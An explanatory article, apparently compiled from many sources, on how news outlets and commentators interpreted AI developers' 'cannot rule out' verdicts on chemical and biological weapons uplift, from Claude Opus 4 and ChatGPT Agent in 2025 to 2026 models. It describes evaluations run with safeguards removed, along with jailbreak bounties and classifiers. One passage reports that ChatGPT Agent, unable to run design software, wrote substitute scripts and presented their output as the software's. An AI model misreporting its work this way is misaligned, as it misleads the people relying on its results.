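# How journalists and policymakers read "cannot rule out" findings about AI weapons uplift

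## What does a developer mean when it says it cannot rule out weapons uplift?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for the ability to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They try to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model over what they could do with other tools, such as a search engine. A model that repeats textbook facts gives almost no uplift, but one that guides an untrained person through a long laboratory procedure and catches their mistakes might give a lot. Biological weapons get most of the attention because a virus can spread far beyond its first victims.

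Tests often fail to settle whether a model provides dangerous uplift, so the developer writes that it "cannot rule out" the possibility. Some readers take this to mean that the model has the dangerous ability. When studies find little or no uplift, readers can make the opposite error and conclude that the model is safe.

### Thresholds, model reports and safeguards

Each developer sets a capability threshold in its own policy, the level of dangerous ability at which it must add stronger safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its report on the model described the relevant threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy these weapons. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a comparable threshold in its Preparedness Framework,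 called High, for models that could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. Both companies also set a higher threshold, which in Anthropic's case concerned models that could substantially help a state weapons programme. Neither company defines "significantly" or "meaningfully" with a number, so every verdict involves a good deal of judgement.

The finding appears in a model report (also called a system card), which the developer publishes with the model to describe its safety tests and conclusions. The developer decides what to leave out of the report. Anthropic withholds some weapons-related thresholds and results because they are sensitive, but it shares the full assessment with its outside testers.

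Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every Claude model before Opus 4 ran under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes what the next level adds. Separate AI models called classifiers monitor what users type and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. Anthropic pays outsiders who find a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the protections, and grants vetted institutions exemptions for legitimate work. It also guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model without protections.

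### Three verdicts and the burden of proof

Testing can show that a model is above the threshold, show that it is below, or leave the question unresolved. In the unresolved case, developers usually say they "cannot rule out" uplift.

Anthropic designs different tests for ruling a dangerous ability out and ruling it in. A rule-out test sets a bar that any dangerous model should clear, so a model that misses it does not have the ability. A rule-in test sets a much higher bar and is harder to run because it usually requires a trial with human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests in 2025 were rule-out tests. On one set of virology tasks, the company treated a score under 50% as evidence for ruling the threshold out, a score over 80% as evidence for ruling it in, and anything in between as a reason for more evaluation.

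A model can score too high for its developer to rule out weapons uplift without being proven dangerous. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, explain that a poor score on the standard question sets is a good sign that a model adds little risk. They consider a good score highly ambiguous, because the questions leave out much of what makes real laboratory work difficult. As a model improves, its developer therefore loses the ability to rule out uplift before any test shows that the model provides it, possibly long before. Anthropic, itself a developer, reported the same difficulty, finding that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine which side it is on.

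A company that cannot rule out uplift still has to decide which safeguards to apply. When Anthropic announced the Opus 4 safeguards, it explained that the policy in force in 2025 required the stronger standard if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Under this policy, the developer must act as though the model has the ability until it shows otherwise.

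The case for this rule is that a missing safeguard could contribute to a pandemic, while a needless one blocks some legitimate questions and uses some extra computing power. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) places biorisk from LLMs among low-probability, high-impact scenarios. In such scenarios, a precaution can be worth taking even when the harm is much less likely than not. There is also a technical reason for the rule. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warns that the company's tests give only a lower bound on ability, since better prompting or further training could draw out more than the testers saw.

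A developer makes a precautionary designation when it treats a model as if it were over the threshold without having shown that it is. The designation is a decision about safeguards. It gives some information about the model, since a developer would be unlikely to apply it to a plainly harmless one, but it does not indicate how likely the model is to have the dangerous ability.

"Cannot rule out" can cover a wide range of probabilities. Suppose a developer rules out that a model is over the threshold only when it puts the probability below 5%, and declares the threshold crossed only above 95%. If testing puts model A at 10% and model B at 90%, the developer must write "cannot rule out" about both and apply the same safeguards, although A is probably below the threshold and B is probably over it. A small change near 5% can also change the verdict. If an older model stood at 4% and its successor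 stands at 6%, the published finding goes from "ruled out" to "cannot rule out".

### What Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in 2025

Anthropic wrote that it "could not conclusively rule out ASL-3 capabilities" in Claude Opus 4, and gave this as the reason for its precautionary decision. It put this more bluntly when announcing the safeguards, writing, "We have not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require the protections". In these statements, Anthropic said that the evidence was too weak to place the model below the threshold and that it would act as if the model were above it. It did not say whether the model was above the threshold, which way the evidence leaned, or by how much.

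Anthropic did rule out the higher, state-level threshold for Opus 4. It also ruled out ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model in the same report. It reserved the right to remove the new protections from Opus 4 if further study showed that the model was below the ASL-3 threshold.

The link between safeguards and ability is weaker still because Anthropic had partly decided to use the stronger protections before it reached a conclusion about Opus 4. After releasing the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided that its next most advanced model would get them even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. Anthropic explained that it wanted to be ready before the need arose and to start refining the protections early.

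OpenAI used different wording in July 2025 for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and run code. It treated the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, while stating that "we do not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm. Three weeks later, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) included almost the same sentence about gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5.

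Anthropic had reported that it could not show that its model lacked the ability, whereas OpenAI reported that it could not show that its model had it. OpenAI's statement alone could also describe a model far below the threshold, so readers need the surrounding text to exclude that possibility. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI explained that its previous models were "already on the cusp" of High, and that several small gains could together move a model over the threshold.

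The word "definitive" also matters, because OpenAI did have weaker evidence. Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT Agent that did not refuse requests. They saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and for researchers who already had laboratory experience. They also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. On a test of repairing faulty laboratory protocols, the model scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but below the median human expert's 42%.

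### Ability, access and attack

All these findings concern what a model could do with its safeguards off. Readers easily confuse that with what a user can get from the released product, and with the chance that somebody carries out an attack.

Testers deliberately remove a model's safeguards to see its full ability. Anthropic gave participants in its Opus 4 trial a version of Claude without safeguards. OpenAI's biological content filters were also off during testing for SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a 2026 outside assessment of an OpenAI model.

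The product the public gets can be quite different. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the company's two top products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A developer can also change the safeguards after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% because they were catching harmless questions, but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology. That decision changed what users could get from the model and was not a finding about its capabilities.

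The chance of an attack depends on whether anyone wants to attack, can obtain the materials and keeps going after failures, none of which model tests measure. A developer can therefore treat a model as over the threshold and still think a catastrophe unlikely. In its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic treated the model as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, but judged that the company's protections made the catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible".

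### The evidence behind the Opus 4 verdict

A trial with human participants came closer to measuring uplift directly than anything else Anthropic published on Opus 4. Such trials were rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with running one, although Ho and Berg also mention a trial with Llama 3, an older Meta model.

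Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Average scores were 25% (± 13) for the control group, 42% (± 11) with Sonnet 4 and 63% (± 13) with Opus 4. Uplift, the average score divided by the control group's, was 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

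Anthropic's analysis had put acceptable risk at an uplift of 2.8 times or less, and significant additional risk at 5 times or more. The result for Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3", which is reasonable with groups this small. If we take the margins at face value and combine their extremes, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 (50 over 38) to 6.3 (76 over 12). This crude range includes both of Anthropic's thresholds, though a proper statistical interval would be narrower.

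The other biological tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Level Anthropic had set | Opus 4 result |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | Below 50% counts towards ruling out, above 80% towards ruling in | 0.83 on one task, 0.72 on the other |
| Virology questions with images | The expert average, 22.1% | Above it, as was the previous model |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on more than 80% of questions (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 |
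| Evading the screening of DNA orders | A workable design that also evades several screening methods | Managed one or the other, never both |
| Laboratory research questions | Human level on all four sets | Human level on three |

Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on one virology task but did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model over three days and noted substantially increased risk in some parts of the route to a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Anthropic did not use a formula to reach a verdict from these results. Sonnet 4 also scored in the middle zone on the virology tasks (0.55 and 0.635), but Anthropic ruled out ASL-3 for that model.

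The published evidence is narrower than the threshold, which covers four kinds of weapon. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. A US nuclear security agency evaluated the nuclear and radiological risks, but the results are not public. The human trial was also a paper exercise, which Anthropic acknowledged is a much weaker stand-in for a real attempt. In 2024, Anthropic had run a laboratory pilot with eight people and fairly basic tasks, and it saw no uplift. But the people without Claude did surprisingly well too, and Anthropic concluded that the pilot gave no strong evidence either way.

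Ho and Berg reviewed eight developers' biological tests in June 2025 and criticized this kind of evidence. Public question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models soon reach the top of such sets, after which the scores are of little use. Outsiders cannot check most of the remaining tests. Ho and Berg cite the Opus 4 trial, for which Anthropic published neither the grading rubric nor the range of possible scores. The level for significant additional risk was five times the control group's score of 25%, or 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible uplift was four times, so the trial could not have reached that level.

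Ho and Berg add that the tests do not fully address the strongest sceptics' doubts that a chatbot can replace a well-equipped laboratory or the skill people acquire only by practice. They think these doubts are valid but possibly overstated, and suspect that only physical laboratory trials could address them.

The critique concludes that the Opus 4 tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in switching on the stronger safeguards anyway. These conclusions are consistent because it would take strong evidence to establish that amateurs can build a weapon with a model's help, while under Anthropic's policy a lack of strong evidence that they cannot is enough to trigger the safeguards. The critique undermines the idea that the tests demonstrated a danger, which Anthropic had not claimed.

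### How the verdicts read in 2026

In reports from the summer of 2026, both companies said they were "treating" their models as having crossed the threshold. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI said it was treating all three models in the family as High capability in biological and chemical risk. That sentence does not include the 2025 clause about lacking definitive evidence.

By then Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, which is close to the old ASL-3 line, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model reaches it if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that it treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

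The fuller wording shows that the first verdict, on CB-1, was still unresolved. In its September report on Mythos 5.1, sixteen months after Opus 4, Anthropic wrote of CB-1 that "it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold". It then said that Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models, which the company had "conservatively treated" as having CB-1 capabilities. Each new model thus receives the same designation as the one before.

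In the same report, Anthropic firmly concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Biology experts who tested the model gave it a median of 2 on an uplift scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insights of a world-leading expert. Anthropic still restricted access to the model's more hazardous biology abilities, as it had done with Mythos 5, so readers cannot infer from safeguards alone what a developer concluded about a threshold.

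In its June report on Mythos 5, Anthropic also placed the model below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that it thought "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic was therefore claiming uplift rather than saying it could not rule it out, though the claim concerns well-resourced groups and a version without protections. A reader who had learned from the 2025 reports to expect only unresolved verdicts would miss this.

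A "cannot rule out" finding can quickly give way to a firm one. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published on 3 September, states that the model meets the Critical threshold. The CB-1 question may stay open for longer. Anthropic wrote in September that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place.

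## What did the news say when developers reported unresolved verdicts?

News coverage of unresolved verdicts ranged from accurate to wrong. Some reporters wrote that the developer did not know whether its model was over the threshold. Others wrote that the model could help people make biological weapons, sometimes a few paragraphs before reporting that the company said it had not shown this. In several stories, the reporter made this mistake when explaining that a company had put its model in a high-risk category, by giving the category's definition as if the company had found that the model met it.

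The stories compared here are selected cases from 2025 and 2026. They show that some reporters read unresolved verdicts as confirmation, but not how often this happens.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

TIME's exclusive on the Opus 4 safeguards, Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025), drew on interviews with Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. The headline was accurate, and "triggers" was fair because Anthropic's policy required the stronger protections if the company could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. But a reader who did not know that rule could assume that a model triggers safeguards only by crossing the threshold.

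In a more alarming opening sentence, Perrigo wrote that the newest AI models "might be capable" of helping terrorists make biological weapons or cause a pandemic, and attributed the claim to Kaplan. The "might" was correct, but the claim was too broad, because Anthropic released two models that day and had ruled out that one of them, Sonnet 4, had reached the threshold.

In the fourth paragraph, Kaplan said that somebody could try to make "something like COVID" or a more dangerous flu, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible". Two paragraphs later, Perrigo wrote that Anthropic was not entirely certain that the model posed severe bioweapon risks, and quoted Kaplan as saying, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Perrigo added that Anthropic could return to its weaker protections if further testing allowed it. This gave readers a good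 account of an unresolved verdict, but those who stopped after the fourth paragraph had read "might" twice in connection with a pandemic without learning how much doubt it expressed.

TIME's story was less balanced on the evidence, reporting only the trial results that pointed towards danger. Kaplan told Perrigo that Opus 4 had performed at a "significantly greater" level in the human trial than both Google search and earlier models, which matches the scores Anthropic published. Perrigo did not report that the measured uplift was within the range Anthropic had set as acceptable, or that every plan contained critical failures.

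NBC's coverage was drier and put the uncertainty near the top. NBC News's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk of users developing weapons* (2025) said directly under its headline that the company was acting as a precaution and had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the benchmark. The third paragraph repeated this, and a later one mentioned that Sonnet 4 did not need the tighter controls. On the website of NBC DFW, the network's Dallas station, a single sentence with the same caveat was one of three summary points above the story, where readers who only skimmed the page would have seen it.

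Smaller outlets also kept the caveat, with some changes. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) began with "powerful and potentially dangerous" AI systems, but its second paragraph correctly attributed the decision to Anthropic's inability to "clearly rule out" help with weapons. RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* (2025) reported that Opus 4 had "not yet demonstrated a need" for such strict controls. This wording makes the model sound slightly safer than Anthropic's verdict did. Anthropic had said that it did not know whether the model needed the controls, but readers could take RTTNews' phrase to mean that Anthropic considered the model harmless.

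Critics of Anthropic had a reason to prefer the stronger reading. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, appeared on the day of the model's release with a subtitle accusing the company of releasing "a model it classified as risky". But the article reported that Anthropic had not definitively determined whether the model required the protections. Its main charge was that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, and had not done so in the promised detail.

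Whether that promise already applied depended partly on what the verdict meant. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was "slightly confused" about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. The commenter asked whether the company had technically broken its promise if Opus 4 was only the latter. Obsolete could answer that Anthropic was now operating at ASL-3 whatever the tests showed, which keeps the charge defensible, but the phrase "classified as risky" is harder to defend.

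Anthropic's own wording had contributed to the confusion. In 2023 the company described ASL-2 as its "current system" and ASL-3 as the "next level of risk", so the levels were labels for models. A spokesperson told Obsolete that a revision in October 2024 had changed this, and that the levels now correspond to increasingly strict safeguards. After that change, "ASL-3" referred to how Anthropic was protecting a model rather than what the model could do. But the name stayed the same, so a journalist who had learned its earlier meaning would naturally keep writing about "ASL-3 models".

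### OpenAI's forecast, June 2025

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected future models to reach its High threshold in biology. Although this was a prediction rather than a verdict, it is included here because it produced very similar headlines and prepared readers for the next verdict.

After interviewing OpenAI executives, the news site Axios published *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). OpenAI had not given a date. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told Axios that "some of the successors" of o3, the company's reasoning model at the time, would probably reach that higher level of risk. "Imminent" was therefore Axios's word, although OpenAI expected models to be able to help novices "soon", which is close in meaning.

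Axios made a different kind of correction in a paragraph labelled "Reality check". It explained that OpenAI was not necessarily predicting new types of bioweapon, and that Heidecke was more worried about novices reproducing threats that experts already knew. This usefully limited the claim about what the models might do. Axios also made clear that OpenAI was describing models without protections. Neither point concerned how sure the company was. Axios had less to correct there, because OpenAI had stated its expectation fairly firmly.

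Fortune's version appeared the next day and relied on the Axios interview. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development*, wrote "will" in the headline and "could" in the first sentence. Both words can be accurate, because a company can be confident that its next model will carry more risk and still be unsure whether anyone could make a weapon with it. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*, a story for the technology site eWeek, put that uncertainty in the headline. Both headlines fit OpenAI's forecast that the models would reach the High level and its warning that people could then misuse them.

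Nolan's story contained two clearer errors. The summary at the top said OpenAI expected some models to reach its "highest risk tier", but the tier in question was High, and OpenAI's framework has a level above it called Critical. Further down, in a background paragraph comparing Claude Opus 4, Nolan wrote that models in Anthropic's third safety level "meet more dangerous capability thresholds" and could do serious harm, for example by helping people develop weapons. Anthropic had applied that level to Opus 4 because it had not determined whether the model met the threshold. The story, published less than a month after the model's release, did not mention this and so presented a precaution as a fact about the model.

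OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High on 17 July, four weeks after the forecast, so Axios's "imminent" was right in one sense. But Heidecke had predicted that models would reach that level, and OpenAI reported that it lacked definitive evidence that this one had. A reader of the June headlines could easily take the July announcement as the prediction coming true.

### ChatGPT Agent, July 2025

Of the stories selected here, those about the launch of ChatGPT Agent contain the clearest examples of reading an unresolved verdict as confirmation. They include Nolan's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) in Fortune, Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* (2025).

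| Outlet | Claim in the headline | Strongest claim in the text | What happened to OpenAI's caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan, Fortune | The model "has the ability to aid" bioweapon development | The model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices | Reported correctly in the sixth paragraph |
| Semafor | The model "raises bioterror risk" | The model could potentially help a novice cause severe harm | Reduced to "might" and "could potentially" |
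| IBTimes UK | OpenAI "classifies" the model as high bio-risk | Tests and audits "confirmed" an ability to give step-by-step help | Changed into a statement about harm that had already happened |

Nolan's headline attributed a warning to OpenAI that the company had not given. OpenAI had written that it lacked definitive evidence of this ability. Her first sentence was lighter and better hedged, listing spreadsheets, travel bookings and, "just maybe", a biological weapon among the things the product might help with. She repeated the error in the second paragraph. After reporting that OpenAI classified the product as having a high capability for biorisk, she wrote, "This means the model can provide meaningful assistance," and described how novices could use it to create known threats.

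That sentence is close to OpenAI's definition of High, and it would follow if OpenAI had found that the model met the definition. But OpenAI had only decided to treat the model as if it did, so the definition describes the risk the company was guarding against. Nolan then gave readers enough information to notice the problem. She quoted an OpenAI researcher who could not "say for sure" that the model would enable a novice in the fourth paragraph, the company's phrase "precautionary approach" in the fifth, and reported the missing evidence in the sixth. She left readers to reconcile the claim that the model can help with the company's statement that it did not know.

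Semafor's headline is easier to defend, because a risk can rise while the ability remains unproven. If the chance that a model can substantially help a novice goes from one in a hundred to one in five, the risk has gone up a great deal, even though the model probably still lacks the ability. OpenAI had reported that the new model was somewhat better than predecessors already close to the threshold, so Semafor could reasonably write that it raised the risk, at least before safeguards. In the first sentence, Semafor wrote more cautiously that the model "might raise" the risk.

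Semafor was less careful with OpenAI's words in the body of the short item. It wrote that OpenAI was treating the model as High because it could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The quoted words are genuine, but OpenAI had used them to describe what it did not have definitive evidence for, and Semafor replaced the beginning of that clause with "could potentially". Semafor's version is still tentative, but it omits that OpenAI had looked for evidence and found it inconclusive.

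Semafor also gave "designing a virus" as an example of the harm, but OpenAI's own tests did not support that example. OpenAI had asked specialists from Signature Science, a national security company, to see whether the model could help invent new biological threats. They found that it was good at summarising published work, but found no significant uplift in designing threats that were new, feasible and dangerous.

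The headline was the most accurate part of the IBTimes UK article. OpenAI staff had used the word "classified" themselves, and the second half of the headline was about stronger safety measures. The body, however, substantially changed OpenAI's caveat. It said OpenAI had no direct evidence that the model "has enabled" severe biological harm, whereas OpenAI's sentence was about whether the model could help a novice cause such harm. The altered version is about whether anyone had already used the model to do so, which was unlikely so soon after its release. It gives the impression that the model was known to be capable of enabling such harm but had not yet done so.

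IBTimes UK then wrote that internal testing and external audits had confirmed that the model was able to give step-by-step assistance that could make biological threats easier to create. The claim had some basis in work by the biosecurity group SecureBio, which had tested the model for OpenAI without its usual refusals. Two of its virologists spent about ten hours probing the model. They reported that it could handle complicated requests combining background knowledge, experimental design and practical help, which gave "a clearer pathway to potential harm". On ten biology questions that required extensive literature searches, the model answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5.

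SecureBio's other results were more mixed. Like o3, the agent failed the hardest virology questions. It only partly succeeded at a task that tested whether it could get a pathogen past an established control. In another task, it could not run some biological design software, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the software's. These tests support the claim that the model gave better help than its predecessor, but they do not establish that the help would be enough for a novice, which was the question OpenAI had left open. "Confirmed" is a fair word for the first claim, but readers would easily take it to cover the second too.

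### Stronger words from company staff

Much of the emphasis in these stories came from the companies. In TIME's story, the reference to a pandemic came from Kaplan, who talked about COVID, a more dangerous flu and a terrorist like Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Kaplan also reminded Perrigo that COVID had killed millions of people. Anthropic's written account was much less specific. The company had declined to give details of the threats that most concerned it, to avoid making attempts at misuse more likely. In its report on the safeguards, it cited "clearly superior performance" on some weapons-related tasks and outside testers who found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

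None of this contradicts the report. Kaplan described the outcome that Anthropic wanted to prevent and explicitly said the company was uncertain. But an outcome with a familiar name is much easier to remember, and works better in an opening paragraph, than a statement that a company has not determined whether its model crosses a threshold.

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote about ChatGPT Agent on social media. He argued that AI models might have been no better than a search engine in 2024, but that this was "definitely not true today" and that "the risk is very real". In the next paragraph he wrote that OpenAI could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to create severe biological harm. He still thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive protections.

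Barak's two statements are compatible, because a risk can be real while the ability behind it remains uncertain. Fortune printed both. IBTimes UK quoted only the comparison with 2024 and reported that Barak had said it to Fortune, although Nolan had identified it as a social media post. Without the second statement, Barak seemed to be saying that the danger was established, when he had been explaining why OpenAI took a precaution.

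Barak also went further than the company's summary, telling readers that, without protections, ChatGPT Agent could narrow the gap in knowledge and "offer advice closer to a subject matter expert". The full model report supports him. Seven outside experts tried the model and judged its answers on protocols and troubleshooting to be, on average, as good as a specialist's. They gave it an average success score of about 7.7 out of 10 across their tasks, but warned that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and judgement. A journalist who listened to Barak and then read the report would have had reason to think that the official sentence understated the evidence. The evidence would have justified writing that experts saw serious potential for misuse, but not that OpenAI had found the ability.

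OpenAI staff also made small changes of verb. In the model report, the company wrote that it had "decided to treat" the launch as High. When Barak and Keren Gu, an OpenAI safety researcher, announced the decision, both wrote that OpenAI had "classified" the model as High capability. Mowshowitz reproduces their posts in *GPT Agent Is Standing By* (2025), a long commentary on the launch. "Classified" normally implies a judgment that the model is dangerous, rather than a choice to handle it as if it were.

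Gu noticed the difficulty and tried to resolve it with a definition. She explained that OpenAI classifies a model as High if, before any safety controls, it could significantly lower the barriers to biological misuse, "even if risk isn't certain". By that definition the classification already allows for uncertainty, and the word "classified" is accurate. The model report instead defines the threshold as an ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe harm, and doesn't mention uncertainty. Nolan's sentence beginning "This means" follows the report's definition. If she had followed Gu's, she would have written that the model might lower the barriers, which would not have contradicted the sixth paragraph.

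### Readers who saw a precaution

Some people read the ChatGPT Agent designation as OpenAI had described it, and approved of it. One was Nikki Teran, a biosecurity consultant at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, she explained the classification differently from Nolan. She wrote that it meant OpenAI believed there was "a risk that Agent could meaningfully help novices" and was taking a precautionary approach. Her explanation is short, correct and understandable without specialist knowledge.

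Teran later praised OpenAI for choosing the High classification "even without definitive evidence of risk". This time she erred slightly in the other direction, by understating the evidence. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence of the ability, but it had considerable evidence of a risk, including the judgement of its outside experts. Someone who read only her phrase might think the company had acted on a hunch.

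Teran read the designation as a decision about safeguards, so her questions were about whether the safeguards would work. She asked how well OpenAI's filters would stand up to jailbreaks, how it would vet researchers who need access to restricted material, and how quickly it would detect a malicious user. None of these questions depends on whether the model was actually over the threshold. A reader who takes the ability as confirmed is more likely to ask why OpenAI released the product at all.

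Mowshowitz also approved, writing that the time to use such safeguards "is when you might need them". He thought OpenAI's decision ought to persuade people who had dismissed Anthropic's, because they might suspect Anthropic of paranoia or of trying to sell something but could not plausibly suspect OpenAI of the same. That argument treats two precautionary designations as independent evidence about the danger. They are some evidence, since two companies with different incentives had examined their own models and become worried, but each had reported that it did not know whether its model posed that danger.

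Teran and Mowshowitz wrote commentary for readers interested in AI or biosecurity, and neither needed a headline for a general audience. But NBC had explained the Opus 4 decision just as accurately in an ordinary news story, so specialist knowledge was not essential.

### Mythos and Fable, 2026

A year later, an unresolved verdict on biology no longer always made headlines. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners and Claude Fable 5, the same model with added safeguards, to everyone. Anthropic found it difficult to say whether the model passed CB-1, the threshold for helping novices make known weapons, and treated it as if it did. Opus 4 had received the same kind of verdict, but the evidence was now stronger. The company reported that the new model gave specific, actionable information, enough to save even experts substantial time.

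Two headlines on the launch focused on what the company did, as TIME's had in 2025, and neither confirmed a weapons capability. Tech Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as the most powerful public model, "gated by safeguards", and said in its summary that the model passed risky questions about biology and hacking to an older one. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) attributed the restriction on Mythos to cybersecurity concerns and did not mention biology in its headline.

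*Behold Mythos!* (2026), an item from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, kept Anthropic's verdict almost word for word. It reported that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 in this way. Anthropic's sentence was easy to copy because it was in plain English and stated the doubt first.

eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly* (2026) was looser. It recalled that Anthropic had kept the earlier Mythos model from the public in April because of acute fears over its "potent hacking and biological capabilities". The phrase presents the biological capability as a known property. In 2025 that would have been a clear case of reading as confirmation. By June 2026 it was closer to the truth, at least for the new model, because Anthropic had stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help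 well-resourced groups.

Anthropic's tests explain why it was willing to go that far. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI on a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. "Potent" is a fair description of that result, but the result concerns highly trained people and doesn't answer the question about novices.

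Coverage of the April model had linked Anthropic to a biological claim in another way. In its summary of a CNN report, Entrepreneur described thousands of security flaws that Mythos had found, then quoted Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher, who warned that the model could enable biological and chemical weapons. The next sentence began "For this reason" and reported that Anthropic was limiting access to about 40 companies. This order makes an outside researcher's warning about weapons look like Anthropic's reason for limiting access. Entrepreneur also reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of using safety warnings as marketing, a reading that treats the warnings as neither confirmed nor honestly uncertain.

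In September 2026, Anthropic's wording became firmer in the summary of its report on Mythos 5.1, the part a hurried reporter would read. Anthropic wrote there that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", though "with some uncertainty". The body of the report still described the question about novices as difficult to answer with full confidence. A journalist relying on the summary could correctly report that Anthropic believed its model had these capabilities. The summary and body differed in the same way as the headline and body of Fortune's coverage of ChatGPT Agent, but less sharply.

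In the same month, Anthropic published a report on people who had misused its models, including scientists whose work could have supported biological weapons. Three outlets handled that hedge differently, though the report contained no threshold verdict on a new model. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026), kept "possible". The Associated Press story *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026), as published by the radio station WDBO, kept "could have". Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, kept neither, although the summary accompanying the story mentioned only "potentially dangerous" research.

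The Associated Press described one of the cases in enough detail to check Leong's headline against it. Someone had asked Claude for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic blocked the request. The company acknowledged that such research could "certainly" lead to better vaccines and treatments, but warned that it could also make the virus more dangerous. Calling this an attempt to build a weapon assumes an intention that Anthropic had not established.

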